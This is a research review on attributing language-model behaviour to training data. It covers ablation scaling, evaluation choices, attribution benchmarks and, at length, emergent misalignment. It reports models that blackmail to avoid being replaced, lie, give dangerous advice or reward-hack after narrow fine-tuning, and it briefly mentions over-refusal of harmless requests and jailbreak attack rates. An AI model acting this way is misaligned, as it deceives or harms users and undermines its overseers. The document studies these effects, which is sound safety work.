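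Even which property of the data matters can depend on the model. The team replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's frequencies but carried no information in their order or context. The replacements kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. The graph in which frequencies account for most of the effect therefore fits Pythia fairly well and OLMo badly.

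Claims about what subliminal learning requires have also depended on training settings. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size is set by a number called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M by training all the weights, with an optimizer that others had suspected could not transmit the preference. That optimizer needed a much higher learning rate than the usual one. The best learning rate probably varies with the LoRA rank as well, so comparing ranks at one learning rate gives another direct effect at fixed settings. Nief and colleagues accurately reported that transfer disappeared in their full fine-tuning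 runs, but their conclusion that LoRA was the cause was too broad.

### When a small ablation carries over

Most ablations use small models because large ones cost too much to retrain. Applying the results to a larger model assumes that the data's effect has the same sign there and, for some claims, the same size. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on OLMo 2 suggest that the sign is more likely to stay the same than the size. Replacing the documents that BM25 linked to exam questions lowered accuracy on all three tests in both the smaller and the larger model. But accuracy on MMLU fell nearly three times as much in the larger model, while accuracy on SciQ fell more in the smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two models may not have learned the same questions beforehand.

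Reflection's account of Beam is unusually detailed about how a developer handles this problem. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Before training it, the company tested each proposed change to the data on a "ladder" of models with roughly 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters, keeping the number of training tokens per active parameter constant. It fitted the validation loss of the unchanged recipe to a curve

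L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation and b is negative. A change's **compute efficiency** is the computation the old recipe would need to reach the new loss, divided by the computation the new recipe used. In an invented case with L(C) = C^(−0.5) + 2, the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.1 with 100 units. If a new corpus reaches 2.091 with the same 100 units, its efficiency is about 1.21, because the old recipe would need about 121.

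Reflection accepted a change only if it reliably raised efficiency across the ladder without harming stability or later evaluations. It treated differences under 5% as noise from seeds and sampling, and found little useful signal in models below 0.5 billion active parameters. The latter finding casts some doubt on conclusions from models the size of GPT2-Small at standard settings, although Wang and colleagues got good rankings from such models by lowering the learning rate.

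Reflection also had to make its small models repeat data about as often as Beam did. Beam's training went through its code data about 2.3 times on average. A smaller model with a shorter run would train mostly on new text if it drew on the full collection, so a small but excellent source would look better than it would after many repeats. Reflection therefore shrank the data available to each small model in proportion to the length of its run, which kept the number of repeats about the same. Attribution experiments also need to account for repetition, because removing a story that appears once in a small model's training may not indicate the effect of removing one that appears several times in a large model's training.

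For the later training stage, each ablation drew half its data from the new source being tested and half from an established mixture. Using so much of the new source makes an effect easier to detect, but the final mixture contained many small sources, so the new source probably made up a much larger share of the data in the ablation than in Beam. If the effect isn't proportional to that share, simply scaling down the ablation result will misestimate the effect in Beam.

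Reflection adjusts the learning rate and weight decay by a formula that depends on model size, batch size and length of training, but not on the content of the data. Its ladder therefore appears to estimate the direct effects of changing the data, without retuning these settings for each corpus. Beam's final validation loss matched the ladder's prediction. This is good evidence that the whole recipe scaled as expected, but weaker evidence about any one change to the data, because errors in separate changes could cancel. Some results may also not hold at larger scales. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the best ratio of factual to general web text can shift considerably between small and large models.

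Behaviour is harder to extrapolate than loss. Reflection trained a model specialized in safe conduct at 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same safety-training setup, and the larger one refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests. Safety training may therefore cause less overcaution in a larger model. To show that scale changed the effect of the safety data, the company would also have to compare each model with a version that had no safety training, because larger models might refuse fewer harmless requests anyway.

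Testing for blackmail requires a model that can read a set of emails, work out that it is about to be replaced and find the compromising message. Models too small to do this have a blackmail rate of zero with or without the hostile stories, so an ablation would show no effect even if the stories do affect larger models. Multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do, like those that Tice and colleagues used, give a measurable result in smaller models. But answering them is a different behaviour from blackmail, and someone would still have to show that the stories affect both in the same way.

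## How evaluation choices shape attribution

A small model's answers to multiple-choice questions about blackmail and a large model's conduct in a staged office can both end up in a results table as a "misalignment rate". The fourth premise of an attribution claim is that such a number measures the behaviour the claim names, and that nobody selected models, prompts or replies according to the outcome. Several steps lie between the trained weights and the number:

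weights → reply → rating → verdict → reported number

A reported evaluation number depends not only on the training data but also on the prompt, the scorer, the threshold that turns ratings into verdicts, and the choice of test items. An ablation that holds these four choices fixed is a fair comparison. But the size of the measured effect depends on each of them, so the same change to the data can have a large effect on one reported number and none on another.

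Suppose a scorer rates misconduct from 0 to 10. Half of a model's replies get a 7 and half get a 3, and removing some documents from the training data lowers every rating by one point. If misconduct means a rating of 7 or more, the misconduct rate falls from 50% to zero. With a threshold of 5 it stays at 50%, and with a threshold of 3 it falls from 100% to 50%. If a paper also publishes the distribution of ratings, readers can see how much the measured effect depends on the threshold.

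The question format can matter just as much. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could produce the same facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but needed 868,000 for negated multiple-choice questions. An ablation evaluated with multiple-choice questions at step 80,000 would probably show no effect, whatever the removed documents had taught the model. For this reason, *FineWeb2* (2025), which compares ways of filtering web text, uses the cloze format in its ablations, comparing the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer instead of asking for a letter.

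*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same approach and keeps only tests on which scores rise steadily during training, exceed chance, contain little noise and rank models consistently. This is sensible because a test on which every model scores at chance cannot distinguish two corpora, but it also selects tests by their results. If the same runs are used to pick the tests and to compare the corpora, dropping the tests with unstable rankings makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

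The number of test items can also overstate the evidence. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training, rated 40 outputs per condition, but generated them from only eight templates. The paper warns that its confidence intervals treat the outputs as independent. If the five outputs from each template had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 40 outputs would carry about as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 13, independent ones.

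### Choosing items by their outcome

Attribution experiments often start with questions the model answers correctly, since there is no point in tracing knowledge it lacks. But a correct answer depends partly on chance, which varies between training runs, so a retrained model may get some of the same questions wrong.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, every training run gets the same 400 right and the same 400 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 200 right. The original model gets 500 right, 100 of them by chance. A model retrained on exactly the same data also gets 500 right on average, but only 450 of those are questions the original got right. Chance alone therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 90% on the questions the original got right, and raises it from zero to 10% on the questions it got wrong.

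Suppose a team picks facts this way, removes the documents that support some of them, and retrains the model. It also tracks control facts that it picked the same way but whose documents it leaves in the training data.

| Model | Targeted facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained on the same data | 90% | 90% |
| Retrained without the documents | 70% | 85% |

Comparing the last model with the original suggests a drop of 30 points. The retrained baseline shows that 10 of those points come from selection, and the control facts show that another 5 come from general side effects of the removal. That leaves 15 points for the documents. The controls alone would also give 15 (85 − 70), but only because both groups contain the same share of lucky answers. If the controls were facts that every run gets right, the team would mistake the 10-point drop from selection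 for an effect of the documents.

Yu and colleagues measured this selection effect on real facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and drew 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. To exclude facts it got right only by chance at the end, they required it to have been right halfway through training too. When they retrained on the same data with eight other seeds, accuracy on those facts averaged 86% and ranged from 80% to 92% across runs. The halfway check couldn't prevent this drop because both measurements came from the same run. An earlier protocol, from the paper that introduced the attribution method TRAK, used the original model's 100% as the baseline, which would wrongly attribute the 14-point drop to the removal of training data. Nadkarni and colleagues' reruns of OLMo 2 avoided this error.

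### Training on the test task

A model can also do well on a test because its training data resembled the test, even if it never saw the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much this had distorted comparisons between models from 2021 to 2024. They took 56 base models and modelled accuracy as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

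where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The team also created such a gap by fine-tuning a set of older models on the practice material, which put them 9 and 22 points ahead of untouched copies. Giving both sets the same further fine-tuning removed the difference.

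Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from being better at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and there was little sign that they knew more. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they were no better than older models in the usual cloze format, but a gap of 11 to 12 points appeared when the questions were rewritten as multiple choice. Switching MMLU itself to cloze almost eliminated the newer models' advantage on that test.

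The paper's causal graph treats training on the test task as a mediator between a model's date and its accuracy, although the title uses the word "confounds". The estimated effect through this mediator was 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, and the direct effect was close to zero. But the direct effect on GSM8K had a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real improvement of about 6 points is still consistent with the data.

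An ablation can have the same two paths:

data → knowledge → score

data → familiarity with the test format → score

Removing quiz pages, for example, might lower a model's MMLU score without removing much knowledge. Fine-tuning both the original and the ablated model on the same practice questions would isolate the removal's effect through knowledge, if the practice is enough to make both equally familiar with the format. The practice format also has to match the test. On MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question where most of the practice questions had four, the adjustment only reduced the newer models' advantage from 3.6 to 2.4 points. With the test questions cut to four options, it reduced the advantage from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant.

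Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The team had excluded six candidate benchmarks for anomalies such as fine-tuning failing to help more than a fifth of the models. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, though agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, competing developers tested this way have a unique equilibrium, in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

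The choice of practice data is a weak point. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that it could shift one model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 16%. They replaced the practice data with reinforcement learning on the test questions, using one labelled example and then rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reportedly beaten the base model by 27 points on average, but the gap nearly vanished with this change. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. They may be right, but their adjustment gives the base model some of the same kind of training that produced the gains. The result therefore shows that the base model can catch up quickly, but not that it could already reason as well.

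As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning a model before testing it measures the model's potential rather than its performance as released. This makes the method unsuitable for attributing misconduct to training data. If Anthropic fine-tuned two models on examples of how to respond to the blackmail emails, the fine-tuning would overwrite the behaviour Anthropic wanted to explain.

### How researchers test attribution methods

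Attribution methods must themselves be evaluated, which involves similar choices. One common test, on which MAGIC did well, is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour after retraining on random subsets of the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that attribution scores computed from untrained, randomly initialized models still did better than chance on this test, especially with TRAK. Some of the correlation must therefore reflect similarities in the data that are visible without any training, so a good result is weak evidence that a method has found what a particular model learned.

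Another test is whether a method can find documents known to contain a fact. Only the removal test described earlier, which retrains the model without the top-ranked documents, directly measures how those documents affect the model's behaviour, which is what most attribution claims are about.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by a more practical standard, how much it helps developers make pretraining decisions. It adds that the examples that have most influenced a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. A method could meet this standard by finding useful data and still be wrong about why the current model behaves as it does.

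### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

The keyword search BM25 beat gradient-based methods in some earlier document-finding tests and lost to them in others. The tests differed in corpus, questions and task, so nobody could tell why the results conflicted. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, released in October 2026, to vary these properties separately. Its two tasks use the invented facts described earlier. One teaches functions that always return the same value, and the other teaches rules for sorting objects into queues. The team varied the number of facts and the number of documents per fact in both tasks. In the function task, they could also add distractors, which are documents that imitate the wording of the test question but concern a different function.

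The score is the share of a fact's N documents that appear among a method's N highest-ranked documents. With the methods in their standard form, more documents per fact made the task harder. TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients, fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty. EK-FAC, an influence function that efficiently approximates the Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK to zero and EK-FAC to 0.06 on average. No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and 0.96 with them.

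However, the distractors differed from the real documents in length as well as wording. They were only about 12 tokens long, roughly a tenth of the length of the real documents, and the standard score divides by length, which favours short texts. When Yu and colleagues summed the scores of a document's tokens instead of averaging them, EK-FAC rose from 0.06 to 0.44 with no other change. Length therefore explains a good part of the apparent confusion over similar words. Distractors as long as the real documents would separate the effect of length from the effect of wording.

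The two changes described earlier, log-odds and top-ten-token scoring, brought several methods close to 1.00 on the functions, with or without distractors. On the sorting rules, the best method reached only 0.55.

The team ran a removal test on the 50 facts that mT5-small had right to see whether the changes also helped with real facts. The training data consisted of 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia abstracts and annotated with the facts they state. Each method selected 11,522 examples to remove, the same number as were annotated as stating the 50 facts. The table gives drops from the retrained baseline in percentage points.

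| Removed examples chosen by | Annotated examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |

The "similar facts" are other facts the model had learned that involve the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces. For TRAK, switching to log-odds meant dropping a factor that shrinks the scores of documents the model already predicts well.

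The paper's headline gain of 4.9 times is TRAK's improvement from a drop of 8 points to one of 40, but this ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Against an assumed baseline of 100%, the drops would be about 22 and 54 points, a ratio of 2.5. Subtracting the drops on similar facts instead gives about 4 and 28 points, a ratio of roughly 7. The gain in points is the better figure to quote because it varies less, from 32 with either baseline to about 24 after the subtraction.

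In the top row of the table, removing every example annotated as stating a fact lowered the model's score by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by 44, even though nearly three quarters of the annotated examples remained. Yu and colleagues explain that the highly ranked examples include some that teach the general pattern of answers for a relation. The annotations may also have missed some supporting text. Either way, scoring a method by how many annotated examples it finds would reward it for finding the wrong examples.

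### Known provenance and real test data

In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, both the training documents and the behaviour are artificial. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, studied an intermediate case, with synthetic training data but real tests. They used a small tabular foundation model, which learns from many example tables how to classify the rows of a new one. They generated 5,000 synthetic classification tasks and recorded how they had made each one, including whether it had missing values, a confounder or a shortcut (a misleading feature that happens to predict the answer). They then tested the model on 22 real datasets. Nobody planted the behaviour, so the records show where each task came from but not what it contributed to the behaviour. Bouadi and colleagues caution that provenance is not causal ground truth.

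The performance measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5%, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with tasks removed repeated the remaining tasks slightly more often.

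The ranking of methods depended on the test. When the behaviour was performance on data with shortcuts, TracIn was better at finding tasks that contained shortcuts, which were 1.81 times as common in its top 5% as in the whole corpus, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But the influence function was better at finding the shortcut tasks that mattered to performance. Removing the shortcut tasks it scored highly did more damage than removing random shortcut tasks, by a difference of 0.030, compared with 0.023 for TracIn. (The abstract's figures for the influence function imply 0.027.)

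That reversal is only suggestive, because the two methods' removal effects differed by just 0.007, while results from the four random removals of 5% had a standard deviation of 0.004. In the test on all tasks, TracIn and TRAK outperformed random removal by only 0.002 and 0.001, differences too small to rank them.

### From planted facts to natural data

Planted ground truth is useful because it makes failure unambiguous. If only certain documents contain a made-up fact and a method can't find them, there is little reason to trust it with a web corpus, where the evidence is more scattered and nobody knows the right answer. Planted tests can also lead to improvements that carry over to real facts. The log-odds score came out of the diagnosis on invented facts. On real facts, it increased the damage from removing examples for all three methods that Yu and colleagues tried, at every number of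 examples removed.

Their other improvement, keeping only the top ten tokens, greatly improved results in the hardest planted tests, but with log-odds it changed the results on real facts by at most six points, sometimes for the worse. BM25 was nearly perfect on the planted facts but worse than every log-odds method on the real ones. In the planted tests, the labelled documents are the only possible source of the answer, so finding them is the same as finding the cause. The 9-point drop shows how much the two can differ with natural text.

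Even for planted facts, the labels identify a set of documents, not the effect of each one. When fifty documents redundantly teach the same function, a method could correctly estimate each document's leave-one-out effect as near zero and still fail the test.

Planted tests are therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them. The natural-data test that supports log-odds is also quite narrow, since it covers one small fine-tuned model, 50 facts and short answers. A tendency to blackmail is even less like a planted fact, because no particular set of documents states it and any annotator would have to guess which stories are relevant. For behaviour like that, a method's record on invented functions is weak evidence of whether its top-ranked documents are the cause. Testing that requires removing those documents and retraining the model.

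## Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They called this **emergent misalignment**. It is a good test case because researchers themselves add the suspect data and compare the result with a control, so they know that the dataset caused the change. They dispute which property of the data was responsible, and how it had this effect. Of the four premises behind attribution claims, the most doubtful is that only the named property changed.

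*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. In the training data, users asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on either control showed no broad misalignment. The secure-code control rules out coding, and fine-tuning in general, as the explanation. The educational control is harder to interpret because its replies are the same insecure code that caused the misalignment.

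### Five rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that harmful content acts directly:

harmful replies → general misalignment

The comparison with secure code supports this, and anyone who screens training data with a harm classifier more or less assumes it. The educational control is evidence against it, as is an experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The experiment fine-tuned a model on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned although nothing in the data was harmful. Answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect.

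Another view is that the data activates a character the model already learned in pretraining:

pretraining → persona → general misalignment

fine-tuning data → persona

The main evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper that compared models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the misalignment and could be used to predict which models would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour, which is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning had strengthened an existing persona than if it had built a new one.

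The style of the data may matter as well as its meaning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, notes that language models wrote all the fine-tuning datasets known to cause the effect. Either the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing might therefore be essential:

format or phrasing → general misalignment

The training prompt and the starting model may also be effect modifiers, just as the starting model is in subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues are the main proponents of the training prompt as a modifier, and some of the evidence for the starting model comes from Paulo and colleagues.

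Finally, the measurement may inflate the effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical replies and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, about unpopular tastes and excrement, and the judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent replies as misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from unfamiliar data eroding safety training. This probably doesn't account for most of the effect, since Vetter and colleagues measured rates of 23% to 27% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice, although the two teams scored replies differently. A lenient threshold also can't explain why insecure code causes misalignment and secure code doesn't, when the same judge scores both.

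Several of these explanations could be true at once. DAGWOOD would help find the omitted common causes among them, but not the effect modifiers or the judge's errors.

### Three attribution studies

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, built the persona explanation into the score itself. They took an "evil" direction v in the model's activations and used its strength as the behaviour measure in an influence function:

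score of example k = ∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lₖ

where a is the activation at one layer on a test input. A much cheaper version omits the gradients and just multiplies v by the activations for the training example. It was about 20 times faster.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained slanted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or school mathematics with mistakes. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had a judge model rate how evil the replies were on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating fell substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. Qwen's rating was only about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but roughly ten times as high after training on a selected subset. The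 insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama.

The good and bad replies in each dataset share a format, so format alone can't explain why some subsets did so much more harm than others. General damage from fine-tuning can't explain it either. But a score that only separated bad replies from good ones would also have produced this difference, so the harmful-content and persona graphs both predict it. Choosing examples with a persona direction doesn't show that the effect ran through the persona, because the direction might just be a good detector of harmful text. The scores also depend on the judge, because Kowal and colleagues computed them from the test replies that the judge had rated most evil. They would therefore also pick out examples that teach the model to write replies the judge wrongly rates as evil.

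A comparison of two versions of the score is more favourable to the persona graph. The version that takes less compute depends on how strongly the text already activates the model's evil direction, and it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. The gradient version, which estimates how training on the text would strengthen that direction, did better. Training on a wrong sum may strengthen the persona even though the sum doesn't look evil.

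Paulo and colleagues used only harmful examples. In their experiments on bad career advice, described earlier, removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment and removing the least influential fifth raised it. They repeated the test using WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, to rank the examples instead. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment only from about 45% to 47%.

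Another experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. Finding the harmful examples is therefore a different task from finding the ones that most affect the model's behaviour.

These results rule out the simplest content graph, in which every harmful reply contributes equally. The examples share a format and a source, so neither is likely to explain the differences between them. Influence scores do depend on the starting model. Rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model. Retraining confirmed that OLMo's own scores generally worked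 better than Qwen's or Llama's for filtering OLMo's data.

Two explanations predict these results equally well. Some advice may be harmful in ways that WildGuard misses, or some examples may strengthen a persona more than others. Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the judge was biased. Following a suggestion from Gupta and colleagues, they removed the statement that the model might be harmful from the judge's prompt. The scores changed little, which makes a biased judge a less likely explanation.

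*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) took the original 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and compared each one's gradient with the gradients of harmful replies that the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time with Mistral Small 24B and 60.4% of the time with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where chance would give 50%. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful replies, the figure was 24.7%, so the secure code usually appeared more responsible for those replies than the insecure code.

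Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain any model to check these scores. Their retraining experiments measured a different behaviour, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). They also used different data, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples called Tulu 3. Removing the top-scoring 20% of examples lowered the success rate of one automated attack on a small Qwen model from 47.7% to 37.0%, while removing a random 20% did not lower it.

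The two sets of code answer the same requests, so the topic can't explain the difference in scores. The content and persona graphs can both explain it, but so could familiarity. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and an example's gradient changes once a model has learned it. Familiarity alone could therefore separate the two sets after fine-tuning but not before. One could test this by fine-tuning a model on half of the insecure examples and comparing the other half with the secure code.

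| Study | Retraining check | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Yes, on four half-benign datasets | Format alone; general damage from fine-tuning | Harmful content, persona, judge's errors |
| Paulo and colleagues | Yes, 12 runs per filter | Equal effects of all harmful replies; same effects in every model | Finer differences in content, persona |
| Reddy and colleagues | Only for jailbreaks, with other data | Coding topic as the source of the scores | Harmful content, persona, familiarity |

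### Why a successful filter doesn't identify the cause

An influence score estimates an example's total effect on the behaviour measure, combining any effect that runs through a persona with any that doesn't. Any causal graph in which examples differ in their total effect therefore implies that removing the highest-scoring examples will reduce misalignment. Retraining without those examples tests whether the score ranks examples well, but it doesn't distinguish between these graphs.

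The relevant properties also tend to occur together. Paulo and colleagues found that high-scoring advice was more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong. Filtering out such advice removes both properties, so we can't tell from the filter's success which one mattered. A developer who only wants to clean an existing dataset doesn't need to know, but a developer writing a new one does, because making the errors milder while keeping the confident manner might leave the misalignment as bad as before.

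A filter may also appear to work better than it does because it changes which prompts trigger misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of replies to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Removing bad examples from a mixed dataset raises the proportion of good ones, so some of the improvement on standard questions might come from misbehaviour being limited to certain prompts rather than removed. This might also explain why insecure code had so little effect in Kowal and colleagues' half-benign dataset.

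### Same replies, different training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the replies. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then tested the model without it. Misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, odd tastes and reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described the code as subtly flawed also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention flaws did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that the prompts that most strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training also protected best against it.

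The replies are identical with and without the added prompt, so neither their content nor their phrasing is enough by itself to produce misalignment on the standard tests. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad replies less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This fits the persona graph well, because if the prompt has already evoked a malicious character, the weights do not have to change to produce one. Tan and colleagues' explanation would also account for the educational control, where the request makes the insecure code unsurprising.

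Later results complicate this account. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models still misbehaved under some innocuous system prompts, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned replies to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its replies were misaligned when the questions were framed as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The training prompt therefore affects which prompts elicit misbehaviour as well as how common it is, so an estimand for emergent misalignment has to specify the test prompts. The starting model also matters, since GPT-4o trained on the same educational data gave only 0.3% misaligned replies with the class framing.

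*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related experiment that adds a training stage before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, models given this extra stage had a misalignment rate of 17% outside the training domain, compared with 41% for a baseline. However, their rate within the domain was also lower, at 21% compared with 49%. The extra stage may have made the models learn less from the risky advice, rather than limiting how far they generalised what they learned.

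### From persona features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues tested the persona graph in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 16.7% and 35.0%. The team then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to their activations. Steering one feature raised the rate to 62% in a version of Gemma 3 27B trained only on good advice. Strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role cut the rate in a misaligned Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. Steering randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

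This is strong evidence that the persona influences the behaviour. The evidence that the fine-tuning data influences the persona is weaker, because the features that fine-tuning strengthened most were not generally the ones with the largest effect when steered. Fine-tuning may therefore affect behaviour partly through paths other than the persona.

The pretraining data is secret, so the team looked for the source of the personas in a public corpus, ranking a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. A high activation shows that the model represents a document's theme similarly to the persona, but not that it learned the persona from such documents. Anthropic's account of the blackmail also does not show that the model learned the behaviour from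 the proposed source.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, the team did fine-tune models on the human-written documents they found, and also on synthetic pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote with those documents as inspiration. In Gemma 3, the human text produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, and the synthetic pairs up to 10.4%. Synthetic pairs based on random documents reached 4.0% at the same learning rate. The choice of documents therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 10 percentage points, and writing new pairs from any web text accounts for the rest.

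Those figures make the failure of human-written text look clearer than it is, because an incoherent reply cannot count as misaligned. At the settings that gave 4.6%, about 32% of Gemma 3's replies were incoherent, compared with 10% for the best synthetic run. Among coherent replies only, the misalignment rates were about 6.7% for human text and 11.5% for the synthetic run. For Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, human text had the higher rate, at 8.6% compared with 7.5% for synthetic pairs. Comparing only coherent replies isn't entirely fair either, since training affects coherence. But each rate is based on 240 replies from a single training run, so it would be premature to conclude that human-written text cannot cause emergent misalignment.

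### Separating format from phrasing

If the difference between human and synthetic text is real, two explanations remain. The synthetic replies read like an assistant answering a request, which may be what links the persona to the assistant's role. Alternatively, something in model-written phrasing may make the persona easier to activate:

answering as an assistant → persona → general misalignment

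model-written phrasing → persona → general misalignment

Vetter and colleagues suggest using human-written instruction data to separate the competing explanations. There is already weak evidence for the assistant-format explanation: when Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, its evil rating rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. But 2% to 3% of that data is toxic, so the model may just have copied the toxic examples.

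A stronger test would start from the harmful medical advice that gave Gemma 3 its misalignment rate of 35.0%. The benign version of that dataset produced no misaligned replies. People would write new answers to the same questions, with the same bad advice and similar length and confidence. A language model would then rephrase the human answers without changing the advice, to check that the human writers hadn't altered its substance. If only one of the two properties matters, the predictions are far apart:

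| Training answers | If the assistant format matters | If model phrasing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice written by a model | 35% | 35% |
| Bad advice written by people | About 35% | About 0% |
| The same human advice, rephrased by a model | About 35% | About 35% |
| Good advice written by people | About 0% | About 0% |

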